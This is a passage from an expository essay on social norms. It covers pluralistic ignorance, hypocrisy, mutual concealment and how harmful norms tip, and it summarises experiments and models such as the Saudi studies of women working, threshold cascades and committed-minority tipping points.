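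The stakes are higher in Saudi Arabia, where by the custom of guardianship a husband usually has the final word on whether his wife takes a job. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked young married men there whether they supported women working outside the home, and how they thought other men like them would answer. The vast majority privately supported it, but they substantially underestimated how many others did. The men had an incentive to guess correctly, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. They underestimated support even among their own neighbours, so the error was not simply ignorance about distant strangers.

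A later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, repeated two questions from the original study and largely reproduced the gap. It also included three questions about how a woman's job affects her family, and the answers to those followed a markedly different pattern. A man may think that women should be free to work and also that children suffer when their mothers have jobs. Whether he misjudges his neighbours may depend on which of these opinions a researcher asks about, so the Saudi gap is specific to particular questions.

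Pluralistic ignorance can develop gradually from a norm that people once had good reason to follow. *Everybody's doing it* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2016) gives the example of the handshake, which may have begun about two thousand years ago as a way for opposing soldiers to show that they held no weapon. It no longer serves that purpose, and it spreads infections. In the paper's model, people choose repeatedly between two options, and each person's payoff is the option's private value plus a bonus for matching the group. A person who matches everyone else gains *J*, the strength of group identity, and a person who differs from everyone else loses *J*. Leaving a unanimous group is therefore worthwhile only if the other option is privately better by more than 2*J*. If *J* is 3, nobody would switch to an option that was better for every member by 5.

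Each person in the model knows how much they would gain by changing, but not how much of that gain is specific to them. Someone who finds the old practice unpleasant can't tell whether it has become unpleasant for everyone or only for them. The model works without anyone condemning anyone, so it explains how a false impression of support can arise before false enforcement makes it worse. In the experiment that tested the model, stronger group identity made bad norms more likely to persist.

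### How peer pressure moves a norm away from what people want

So far the group has either accepted or rejected a norm, but opinions usually lie along a range. *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms*, by the economists Moti Michaeli and Daniel Spiro, examines where a norm can settle in that case. Their example is a Muslim girl choosing what to wear to school. Her own taste lies somewhere between no headwear and a burqa, and she feels pressure from each classmate who dresses differently from her. Every classmate faces the same choice. A norm exists if a sizeable group with different tastes ends up wearing the same thing, and it is biased if it differs from the average taste.

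A norm can exist only if even a small difference in dress attracts a good deal of pressure, further differences add less, and people care enough about the pressure. If small differences instead attract almost no pressure and large ones attract a lot, each girl can move slightly towards her own taste with almost no penalty, and no two girls with different tastes will dress exactly alike.

The discomfort of going against one's own taste can also grow in either way, and this determines who follows the norm. Suppose a girl's classmates all follow the norm, and the pressure on her if she followed her own taste would be 1.2 times the square root of the distance between that taste and the norm. The table compares this pressure with discomfort that grows in proportion to the distance, and with discomfort that grows as the fourth root of the distance, rising steeply at first and then levelling off.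 The numbers are only illustrative.

| Distance of her taste from the norm | Pressure she avoids by conforming | Proportional discomfort | Discomfort that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1.75 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

If a girl's discomfort is proportional to how far she compromises her taste, she conforms when her taste is close to the norm and follows it when it is far away. Michaeli and Spiro call this familiar pattern an alienating society. The pattern reverses in what they call an inverting society, where discomfort levels off as the compromise grows. A girl who mildly disagrees with the norm does as she likes, because even a small compromise would bother her a lot and gain her little. A girl who strongly disagrees conforms, because following her taste would make her very conspicuous, and once she has compromised at all, going the whole way makes her feel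 only a little worse.

More people strongly disagree with a biased norm, one far from the average taste, than with a central one. In an alienating society these people refuse to follow the norm, which makes a biased norm harder to sustain. In an inverting society they are the ones who follow it, so a biased norm has more followers than a central one and needs weaker conditions to survive. A small group could therefore establish an extreme norm that outlasts both the group and everyone who liked it.

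This is mathematically possible, but the paper's opening examples (student drinking, honour killings and racial segregation) don't show that those societies were inverting. They are cases of biased norms that other researchers had described. One could check by looking at who conforms. The model is a good candidate to explain a norm if people with mild objections openly ignore it while its strongest private opponents obey it. The model also treats pressure as an automatic result of being different, so it can't explain why people choose to condemn others.

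### Whether people really disagree in private

This research depends on distinguishing what people think from what they say, but researchers can observe only what they say. Even in an anonymous survey, a Saudi man may say he supports women working because he thinks educated people expect it. Men's later behaviour offers some reassurance that their answers were sincere. Those who learned the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for jobs, which would be strange if they had privately opposed women working.

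People may also lack a settled opinion to conceal. Rasmusen takes from Kuran's book a survey in which 46% of white Americans described black people as "irresponsible" when first asked about affirmative action, but 23% did when the questions came in the other order. The first question may have made people more willing to admit a view they already held, or it may have partly created the view. Kuran's secret ballot doesn't settle this, since its result could also depend on what voters had just been discussing. Small gaps between private and perceived opinion therefore deserve less trust than large ones that appear under several wordings.

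Apparent falsification may also be sincere deference. In Rasmusen's example, a party at a Korean restaurant lets one member choose the dishes because the others trust that person's judgment more than their own. Many of the wine tasters may likewise have thought that four people, most of whom had taken a wine course, probably knew better than they did. But deference can't easily explain why similar students favoured the dissenter in private and the majority in public, because a student who trusted the majority should have favoured it in both conditions. Asch's participants also stopped giving wrong answers when they could answer anonymously.

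Politeness is a weaker explanation for these results, though it surely accounts for plenty of insincere praise elsewhere. A polite student would give everybody better grades in public, but students who had praised Sokal's text gave the dissenter worse grades in public than in private. The wish to look consistent is harder to rule out. A student who has just called a wine poor will look foolish praising the one person who called it excellent. This motive is close to wanting to look sincere, but it requires no fear of true believers. Willer and colleagues accept that they did not establish what their participants were consciously trying to do.

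People who enforce a norm insincerely can also come to believe in it over time. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 2,671 people and found that learning how common a behaviour is changes both people's beliefs about whether others approve of it and their own moral judgments. Similarly, Prentice and Miller found that male students' attitudes to drinking tended to drift towards what they wrongly thought was the norm. If this continues long enough, a false belief about what others think can become true. Telling people what others privately think would then no longer weaken the norm, even if the practice was as harmful as before.

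## Hypocrisy, concealment and the cost of honesty

Condemning others makes a person look sincere only because observers take condemnation as evidence of how the condemner behaves. They have some reason to, because if honest people find it easier than dishonest ones to speak up against cheats, those who speak up will be more honest than average. But once observers trust condemnation, people with something to hide also have a reason to condemn.

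### Punishment as evidence of character

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, modelled people who must choose a partner without knowing whom they can trust. Trustworthy people do best by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, while exploitative people do best by cheating. The person choosing can't see which type someone is, but can see whether they punished a stranger for being selfish towards somebody else. How much people lose by punishing varies, and Jordan and colleagues assume that the loss is small more often for trustworthy people. They gain more from a victim's gratitude because they keep up long relationships, and their many partners protect them from revenge.

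Suppose one-third of people are trustworthy, and an observer gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 1 to an exploitative one. Punishing is cheap for 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones, and people punish only when it is cheap. Two-thirds of those who punish are then trustworthy, compared with a quarter of those who don't. Observers should accept punishers and reject everyone else, and the prospect of acceptance makes punishing worthwhile. (These figures reproduce the settings of the paper's main simulation.)

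Punishment loses this value when observers have a more reliable signal. Suppose they can also see whether people help strangers, which is easy for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. Someone who punishes but doesn't help now has only a 31% chance of being trustworthy, so observers should ignore punishment and choose helpers.

The researchers tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of participants. In the first stage, one member of each pair had a chance to pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money, a chance to share money themselves, or both. The second member learned what the first had done and decided how much money to send them. The researchers tripled that amount, and the first member chose how much to return. The differences below are in percentage points.

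| | Only punishing possible | Only helping possible | Both possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | | 30% |
| Extra sent to punishers | 16 | | 4 |
| Extra returned by punishers | 8 | | none |
| Share who helped | | 81% | 82% |
| Extra sent to helpers | | 39 | 37 |
| Extra returned by helpers | | 25 | 22 |

Punishers were more trustworthy when punishing was the only thing they could do, but helping was about three times as informative about trustworthiness. When helping was also possible, participants still sent punishers slightly more money, although punishers returned no more than anyone else. Fear of punishers doesn't explain this trust, because in a further experiment punishers again received 16 points more in the trust game, but only 3 points more in a game where the reason to be generous was that the other player might retaliate.

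Later studies also found that punishment is a weaker signal than helping. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both punishing and helping when somebody was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and observers preferred helpers. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who helped without first checking the cost were more trustworthy, but people who punished without checking were not.

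One reason may be that punishers can have bad motives. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave players $20, which they could keep or split evenly with someone else. Some players knew that a third person could take $5 or $10 from them. This alone did not change how often they shared, but they shared less if they also knew that the third person would earn a bonus for taking the money. In a version with repeated rounds, a bonus of 5 cents made punishers more likely to punish both selfish players (72% of the time instead of 51%) and players who had shared (23% instead of 8%). But sharing dropped in the first round with a paid punisher, before players had experienced unfair treatment. In another version, the researchers programmed the punisher to punish every selfish choice and no fair one. Players shared more as the rounds went on, but after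 eight rounds those facing a paid punisher still shared less than those facing an unpaid one.

When 399 participants who could be punished chose the conditions they thought would earn them the most, 42.5% asked for a paid punisher, 33% for no punisher and 24.5% for an unpaid one. But those who chose paid punishers with severe powers earned about 20% less than they would have with no punisher.

Approval is also a reward, so a crowd that applauds whoever condemns most loudly may make condemnation less informative in the same way. But Alam and Rai tested only money, and in Jordan and colleagues' model, honest people are willing to punish because it earns them a good reputation. Rewarding condemnation does no harm in that model as long as honest people still find condemning easier than dishonest people do.

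### Why people dislike hypocrites

Verbal condemnation is much easier to fake than a fine, because the speaker gives up almost nothing. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand studied how people judge it in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first of their five studies, in which 619 participants read about characters such as an athlete on performance-enhancing drugs and a student cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the offence, but only when they had no information about the character's own behaviour. In the second study, condemning an offence improved someone's reputation more than saying outright that they didn't commit it.

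This gives people a reason to resent hypocrites, who gain a reputation for good conduct without behaving well. In the third study, participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of one who did it and denied it. The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a practice but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning anyone. In the last study, participants did not show this leniency to hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious offence.

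Honest hypocrites, who admit to doing what they condemn, are the best evidence that people object to the deception in hypocrisy. They are as inconsistent and as weak-willed as ordinary hypocrites, so a dislike of either trait would have counted against them too. However, participants were judging fictional strangers, so they had no alliance to protect or political opponent to embarrass.

### When the worst offenders imitate the best people

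In *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, Hallman and Spiro (2022) ask why the people a society most despises would imitate those it most admires. One of their examples is a former Swedish police chief and adviser on gender equality who campaigned for women's rights for years before he went to prison for rape and other sex offences.

The worked example divides a population into three equal groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, admired people have a private trait of 0, middling people ½ and despised people 1. Each person chooses a behaviour on the same scale. Pretending causes discomfort equal to the square root of the distance between trait and behaviour, so even a small pretence is unpleasant, and each further increase adds less discomfort. Each person also loses 4/3 times the average trait of everyone who behaves as they do, because observers can judge them only by their behaviour.

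A despised person who behaves honestly loses 1.33. If no one else were pretending, they would lose only 1 by imitating an admired person, from the discomfort of pretending. But as more despised people pretend, observers become more suspicious of anyone who seems admirable. When a third of the despised are pretending, these pretenders make up a quarter of the people who seem admirable. Each pretender then loses 1 in discomfort and 0.33 in esteem, the same total as for honesty, so no more of the despised switch. Middling people stay honest because they lose 0.67 that way and would lose 1.04 by pretending to be admirable (0.71 in discomfort and 0.33 in esteem).

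The best and the worst people therefore behave alike, and nobody can tell them apart.

| Weight on esteem | Share of despised people who pretend | Share of apparently admirable people who are pretending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 17% |
| 1.33 | 33% | 25% |
| 1.4 | 40% | 29% |

Harsher condemnation of an offence will presumably make people care more about escaping suspicion of it. In this model, that leads more offenders to pretend to be virtuous. This result assumes that the discomfort of pretending levels off as the pretence grows, as it does in Michaeli and Spiro's inverting society. If large pretences were disproportionately unpleasant, people with slight faults would pretend to have none and the worst offenders would be exposed. The economist Douglas Bernheim explained ordinary conformity this way in 1994.

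Hallman and Spiro support the model mainly with anecdotes about virtuous offenders, who make the news partly because their cases are surprising. Some survey evidence is also consistent with the model. Young (2023), in *People who say they hold strong moral values*, describes research in which people who claimed a strong moral character were more likely to excuse in themselves what they condemned in others, especially if they worried about their reputation. This shows a double standard among people who profess virtue, but it doesn't show that the worst people profess it most. The model also leaves out the chance that someone will expose the pretenders, which is central to the argument for condemning hypocrites.

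### The case for condemning hypocrites

*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (Jeffers and Schaefer, 2025) starts from two oddities. Good words usually count in a person's favour even if their deeds are bad, but a bigoted employer who denounces racism seems worse for doing so. People also condemn hypocrisy when they object to neither the words nor the deed. For example, left-wing critics attacked a politician from Hungary's anti-LGBT governing party for attending an orgy with other men, although most of them see nothing wrong with that.

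The two philosophers argue that both oddities make sense if condemning hypocrites keeps moral talk informative. They imagine a vegan organisation that wants to hire a committed vegan. An applicant gains 1 by getting the job. The employer gains 1 by hiring a vegan, 0 by hiring a meat-eater, and something in between, say 0.6, by leaving the post empty. Suppose half the applicants are vegans. If lying carries no penalty, every applicant claims to be vegan. Hiring then yields the employer 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so it hires nobody, not even the sincere vegans.

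Now suppose hypocrites suffer a penalty of *c*. A meat-eater who lies to get the job ends up with 1 − *c*, so admitting to eating meat is better when *c* is above 1. The employer can then believe what applicants say, hires the vegans, and gains 0.8 on average. Since employers don't catch every liar, the average penalty across all liars, caught or not, has to exceed 1. If employers catch one in five, the penalty for those caught must be more than five times the value of the job.

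If observers let good words offset bad deeds, everyone would say the good words, which would then mean nothing. If people condemned hypocrisy only when they disliked the deed, smokers would never condemn a secret smoker who preaches against smoking, so fewer people would deter such preachers. Jeffers and Schaefer think their account improves on the view that hypocrites do wrong by exempting themselves from a standard they apply to others. On that view, hypocrites should apologise to the people they blamed, but they usually apologise for failing to live up to their own standard.

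The argument implies that a group that is hard on hypocrites gets more complete obedience to its harmful norms as well as its good ones. In the vegan example, an applicant who admits to eating meat only misses out on a job, but many groups also condemn people who admit to rejecting a norm. The safest course for someone who rejects the norm is then to obey it in private as well as in public.

Jeffers and Schaefer's explanation also works only if hypocrites fear the people they are trying to impress. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024) reports that people are more inclined to accuse their enemies of hypocrisy and to defend their allies. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies with 962 people, in which participants blamed someone more for environmentally damaging behaviour if that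 person had spoken up for climate protection than if they had said nothing. This extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the hypocrite belonged to the participant's own political side. A climate campaigner mostly depends on the trust of other campaigners, so the people a hypocritical campaigner most needs to impress seem to penalise the hypocrisy least.

Jeffers and Schaefer anticipate part of this objection. They reply that politicians want votes from people outside their party, so even an accusation made in bad faith can deter them. They also suggest giving special credit to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side. This would strengthen the norm where it seems weakest, but whoever tried it would face their allies' anger.

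### Silence and false certainty

In the vegan example, sincere people have practically nothing to fear because they never do what they condemn, but real people sometimes lapse. Suppose the organisation catches half of the lying meat-eaters, and catches 30% of the sincere vegans in a lapse that looks like hypocrisy. The penalty must be above 2 to deter the liars, but above 3.33 the sincere vegans also do better by saying nothing. If observers can't distinguish a lapse from a lie and catch both equally often, no penalty will silence only the liars.

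In *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, Jordan and Sommers (2022) write that society suffers when people stay silent on moral issues, but that anyone who speaks up and behaves imperfectly may look like a hypocrite. Hypocrites don't always fare worse than other wrongdoers, so the risk varies from case to case.

People who avoid hypocrisy by professing a standard they can meet can be judged more harshly than hypocrites. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants, comparing people who said "It is never okay to lie" and then lied with people who said "It is sometimes okay to lie" and then told an equivalent lie. Participants generally judged the second group more harshly, although only the first group were hypocrites. In five of the studies, the difference in moral ratings was between 0.34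 and 0.71 standard deviations, or fairly small to fairly large by the usual conventions in psychology. People who said lying is sometimes acceptable were also judged more harshly than people who took no position.

Very few participants believed that lying is never acceptable, yet they placed more trust in people who said so. They took the claim as a sign of future honesty, even from someone who had lied. Participants knew that admitting a more moderate view would count against them, as did the American government officials in the study. Huppert and colleagues think this helps explain why hypocrisy is so common. It is also a clear case of preference falsification, since people privately hold a moderate view of lying but have good reason to profess a strict one.

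This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that dislike of hypocrites keeps moral talk informative. If it did, saying "never" would be risky for a liar. But liars did better by saying it, so honest and dishonest people both have a reason to say the same thing. The studies don't show that participants were wrong to trust absolutists, because the researchers made both kinds of speaker lie. In ordinary life, people who say they never lie may lie less often.

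People judged the honest hypocrites in the 2017 research more favorably than the candid liars in the 2023 research, although both groups told the truth about themselves. The honest hypocrites admitted to breaking a rule they still upheld, while the candid liars said that the rule against lying has exceptions. People seem ready to forgive someone who confesses a lapse but still upholds the standard, which makes it hard for anyone to say publicly that a standard is too strict.

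Fear of condemnation can also lead people to hide more. In Hallman and Spiro's example, an expected penalty of 0.33 for pretending would be just enough to stop all pretence. But if the weight on esteem rose from 1.33 to 1.6, a fifth of the despised would start pretending again. Condemning the underlying offence more harshly therefore encourages the concealment that condemning hypocrites discourages, and an angry public often does both at once.

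### Guilt, shame and mutual protection

People who are hiding something may start to protect each other. In *Guilt, Shame, and Depravity*, the essayist Benjamin Ross Hoffman distinguishes three attitudes a person can take after breaking a community's rules. Guilt, in his sense, is the intention to own up and make amends, and it ends once the person has done so. Shame is the intention to conceal. An ashamed person has to keep a public story separate from a private one, which is tiring, so they often half-forget what they did and steer others away from the subject. Hoffman gives himself as an example. He had a conscientious persona at work, and in that persona he couldn't explain why he stayed up late procrastinating on the internet.

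He calls it depravity when shame becomes a strategy, in which people obstruct inquiries into one another's misconduct and expect the same in return. They can't meet to arrange this because each is avoiding the memory of what they did, so they recognise each other by behaviour, such as readily disapproving of anyone who asks questions. If an inquiry goes ahead anyway, they direct it towards someone who is ashamed but not part of the arrangement. That person may well confess, and the others can then blame them for as much as possible. This adds to Hoffman's account of how majorities blame minorities, because the target stands out by being more honest than the rest.

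He argues that harsh or badly designed penalties push people from guilt towards shame, and that making the penalties milder won't reverse this, because someone who avoids thinking about an offence won't notice that confessing has become safe. His suggested remedies include work in which physical reality exposes mistakes, therapy with drugs such as MDMA, and brief violence against concealment. Such violence would be dangerous if the person using it were wrong about who was hiding what.

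*Guilt, Shame, and Depravity* is a conceptual essay without data, and much of what it describes has a simpler explanation that requires no special attitude to wrongdoing. Suppose an employee would lose 10 if exposed, and an inquiry into a colleague has a 30% chance of uncovering the employee's own offence. Obstructing the inquiry then avoids an expected loss of 3, so the employee will do it if obstruction itself carries a smaller expected loss, say 2. If the penalty for the original offence fell to 5, obstruction would avoid an expected loss of only 1.5, and the employee would let the inquiry proceed. Hoffman expects such reductions to have much less effect on people who have already settled into concealment. Researchers could test this by studying whether people who have long covered up for one another confess when offered an amnesty.

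A commenter on the essay also objected that if clothes conceal something shameful, everybody except nudists seems to be depraved. Hoffman answered that people who would rather not cover up but have to are oppressed, people who would feel bad about being seen are ashamed, and only those who enjoy the naughtiness of revealing clothes are depraved. This answer is consistent, but it makes the classification depend on private feelings that an observer can hardly check.

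A more serious objection concerned Germans who hid Jews from the Nazis. They too relied on allies to mislead investigators, and they were right to. The same reader mentioned politicians who shield members of their own party without thinking anyone has done wrong. Hoffman replied that in both cases the conspirators already know what they are doing together, so they do not need to recognise each other by subtle signs. His definition also requires people to believe they are doing something bad, which the rescuers presumably did not.

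That reply works for the rescuers but not for every persecuted group. Where homosexuality was a crime, gay people often had to recognise strangers by hints, and some had grown up believing their desires were sinful. If they covered for one another, they would meet every part of Hoffman's definition. But he describes concealment from the standpoint of a community whose rules deserve respect. Under an evil Schelling point, mutual concealment may be the only protection its targets have.

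Constantin (2024), in *Normativity and Anti-Normativity*, suggests instead that people resist moral judgment because they mistrust the judges. Someone whom cruel or unfair people have called "bad" may not believe that the next judge will be fairer. Such people often insist that what they do is wrong but that it should be all right to be wrong. Constantin thinks this protects a desire, innocent or sinister, that they secretly value but can't defend aloud. On this account, a community could win people over by showing that its penalties are mild and its judges listen. Constantin has no data either, but this seems a better guess than Hoffman's about people who have harmed nobody, and a worse one about people who have.

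### Full candour or whatever pays

A group can also conceal things from itself. The writer Zack Davis describes a coalition that wants both an accurate picture of the world and grants from an Emperor who is wearing no clothes. If its members record his nakedness in their shared notes, word may get out, and the Emperor's officials will favour applicants who seem more loyal. The members refuse to lie outright, but they consider a compromise in which they tell the truth unless doing so would make grants more than *x* per cent harder to win. They suppress more as *x* gets smaller, and nothing if *x* is infinite.

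Davis argues that no compromise will last. The members have to choose *x* using their current beliefs, which depend on what they have already left out. Suppose they begin by omitting anything that would make grants at least 10% harder to win. The omissions give them too favourable a view of the Emperor, so at the next review they underrate what they are missing and lower the threshold to 8%. Davis compares this to an old thought experiment in which Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder, and also more willing to take the next pill.

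A slide of this kind stops only at a focal point, and Davis sees only two on a continuous scale. One is to tell the whole truth whatever happens, and the other is to do anything short of outright lying to win the money. The group may eventually split if its members are drawn to opposite ends.

Critics replied that stable compromises exist. American law protects free speech but makes many exceptions, and other democracies that ban Holocaust denial have not slid into general censorship. People need a focal point when they can't communicate, but people who can talk to each other can write down a rule and build a tradition around it. One well-known compromise is the Kolmogorov option, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Its followers pursue the truth freely in subjects that the authorities don't care about, such as pure mathematics, and avoid challenging official beliefs elsewhere.

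The theory of categorical norms supports the critics here. In Moshe Hoffman and colleagues' model, a norm based on a numerical threshold breaks down because people near the line can't be sure what others will do, but a norm based on a category can hold. A rule like "omit whatever makes grants 10% harder to win" sets a threshold that each member would have to estimate separately, whereas everyone can see whether a colleague has followed a categorical rule like "publish everything except remarks about the Emperor's clothes". Davis may therefore be right about percentage rules but wrong about compromises in general. His other worry remains, though, because members who never discuss the clothes may forget why they agreed not to.

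Another objection was that practically no organisation sits at either extreme. Davis could answer that organisations are still moving there, but then he would need to say how long that takes. One critic noted that the forum where they were arguing had apparently stayed between the extremes for more than ten years. Davis offered no evidence that groups tend to slide towards an extreme, and readers who found the idea plausible asked how anyone could check it.

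It is also unclear what full candour would involve. Nobody has time to write down every inconvenient thought, so even a scrupulously honest group must choose what to investigate and what to publish. A naturalist who studies bees has less time for beetles, and no one would call that dishonest. But a person can also mislead others, perhaps without realising it, by choosing convenient facts and leaving awkward ones for later. If members can't tell whether a colleague is being fully candid, they will have trouble converging on candour, even if it is a conspicuous ideal. A ban on outright lies is much easier to check, which gives the less honest of Davis's two focal points an advantage.

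Critics also objected that losing a grant is a mild penalty. Telling some truths can put a speaker in prison or get their child bullied at school, and people in that position would risk far more by following a rule of full candour. Davis thought readers could extend the example themselves, but he conceded that a different one, such as a parent protecting a family, would have made silence look more reasonable.

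A group that wants an honest compromise could announce that it sometimes leaves out awkward facts, but the findings of Huppert and colleagues suggest that outsiders would then probably trust it less than a rival that falsely claimed to tell the whole truth. The group therefore has a reason to claim to be fully candid when it isn't, and a member who pointed this out would seem disloyal.

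## How a harmful norm gives way

The first member to contradict the group takes all of its disapproval, but the second has company, and the tenth has little to fear. People differ in how much company they need before they will speak up. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) uses this difference to explain why one group can change suddenly while a seemingly identical one never does.

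### Thresholds

A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten colleagues privately reject a norm, and their thresholds for saying so are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody speaks, because even the two boldest are waiting for someone else to start. Then one of those two gets a job offer elsewhere and stops worrying about what colleagues think, so her threshold falls from 1 to 0. She speaks, and the other colleague with a threshold of 1 follows. Two people have now spoken, so the colleague with a threshold of 2 does too, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

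An opinion survey would not have predicted this, since all ten opposed the norm both before and after the job offer. A survey about thresholds would have shown an average of 4.6 before and 4.5 after, a difference most pollsters would ignore. In Granovetter's own example, 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99 all end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. He imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

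In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, with thresholds now written as shares of the group. If a share *r* has spoken so far, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Before the job offer, *F*(0) = 0 and *F*(1) = 1, so silence and everyone speaking are both equilibria. The job offer raises *F*(0) to 0.1, so silence is no longer an equilibrium, but everyone speaking still is.

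Real cascades may be less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make the group's behaviour more predictable. Suppose each of the ten colleagues has a 5% chance each day of telling the truth whatever the others do. The chance that nobody does so in ten days is then below 1%, and one person telling the truth is enough to set off everyone else, even with the original thresholds. Nobody could predict the day it would happen, but the outcome would no longer depend on whether one person had a job offer.

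### Publishing what people privately think

Telling people what others think can make speaking or acting seem safer. Bursztyn and colleagues tried this with 500 young married Saudi men, who tended to underestimate one another's support for women working outside the home. The men attended sessions of 30, all from the same part of Riyadh. A random half learned how many men in their session had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app, and the researchers phoned them three to five months later.

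| | Men told nothing | Men told the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job-matching app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. The information made no difference to the other men, which is good evidence that it worked by correcting a mistake. The sample was too small to establish whether more of the wives ended up in jobs, and the later figures rely on what husbands said over the phone.

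The researchers also checked whether men were giving the answer they thought a researcher wanted. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed with the statement when asked directly. Others saw it in a list of policy positions and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The researchers compared their totals with those of men whose list omitted the statement, and estimated that 80% agreed with it. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives had very small misperceptions, but a large fraction of men rarely discussed it.

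In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told a randomly chosen group of the women about the 82% result. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 26%. The women heard the result from an employer and made the choice themselves, so the approach does not depend on reaching husbands first.

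Publishing private opinion can work this way only when people underestimate how many others share their view. If most people sincerely support a harmful norm, an accurate survey will strengthen it.

### A committed minority

If enough people stick to a new behavior however badly it goes for them, they can get the rest of the group to switch. Earlier estimates of the share needed ranged from 10% to 40% of the group. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured this share with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, participants and their randomly assigned partners saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different one.

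In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the attempt failed, and by the last round an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the attempt succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

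A committed minority of a quarter can be enough because people judge by a limited number of recent meetings. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered the last twelve and chose whichever name had been more common. If confederates are 15% of the people someone meets, the new name will be the more common one in that person's memory about 0.3% of the time, counting half of the ties. If they are 25%, this happens about 3.4% of the time. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, and in Centola and colleagues' model the spread of the new name becomes self-sustaining when confederates make up about 24.3% of a large group.

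The researchers stress that this percentage does not hold everywhere. Nobody in the experiment cared which name the group settled on or thought the new one improper, and the penalty for a mismatch was the same for everyone. Participants also met at random. In the simulations of false enforcement, by contrast, a few believers could spread an unpopular norm if they lived next to each other, because they needed to win over only one neighbourhood at a time.

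### When change fails

A norm can survive when everyone knows that most people want it gone. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created 54 small societies from 1,020 students, most with 20 members. In each period, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then, one by one, members began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that grew with the share of the society choosing the other colour. The students knew how fast preferences were changing, so mistaken beliefs can't explain why a society stayed blue.

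Let *b* be what a student gains from choosing green, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share already choosing green. Switching to green raises the expected penalty by *p*(1 − 2*q*), so a student gains by switching when *q* is above the tipping point, ½ − *b*/(2*p*). If *b* is 2, the tipping point is 30% when *p* is 5 and 43% when *p* is 14.

| What the researchers did | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
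|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Raised the benefit of change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lowered the penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Let students set the penalty | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Held a poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Announced what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Made the society smaller | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Rewarded those who led | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Showed everyone's choices immediately | 43% | 1 of 6 |

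(A later article by the same economists, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, gives ten successes out of twelve for the poll and the announcement together, instead of nine.)

When students set the penalty for dissent themselves, five of the six societies stayed with a colour that nearly everybody had come to dislike. This is the most discouraging result for reformers. The students could have set the penalty close to zero, but those who still preferred blue began by setting high penalties. Students who preferred green then raised theirs too, partly to avoid a messy transition and partly in reaction to penalties they had just paid.

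The poll is more encouraging. Students could already work out that most people preferred green, so they learned little about preferences from it. It probably helped by giving everyone the same reason, at the same time, to expect others to switch. Faster news about behaviour mostly had the opposite effect, because would-be leaders quickly saw that nobody was following them.

The people who led a change usually lost money by doing so, even when it succeeded. They tended to be comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, a modelling study, suggests that people who always oppose the status quo are particularly useful for bringing about change. In the model, change requires only about half as many of them as of people who ignore social pressure. They can also lead the group back if the old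 choice becomes the better one again.

### Pledges and the end of footbinding

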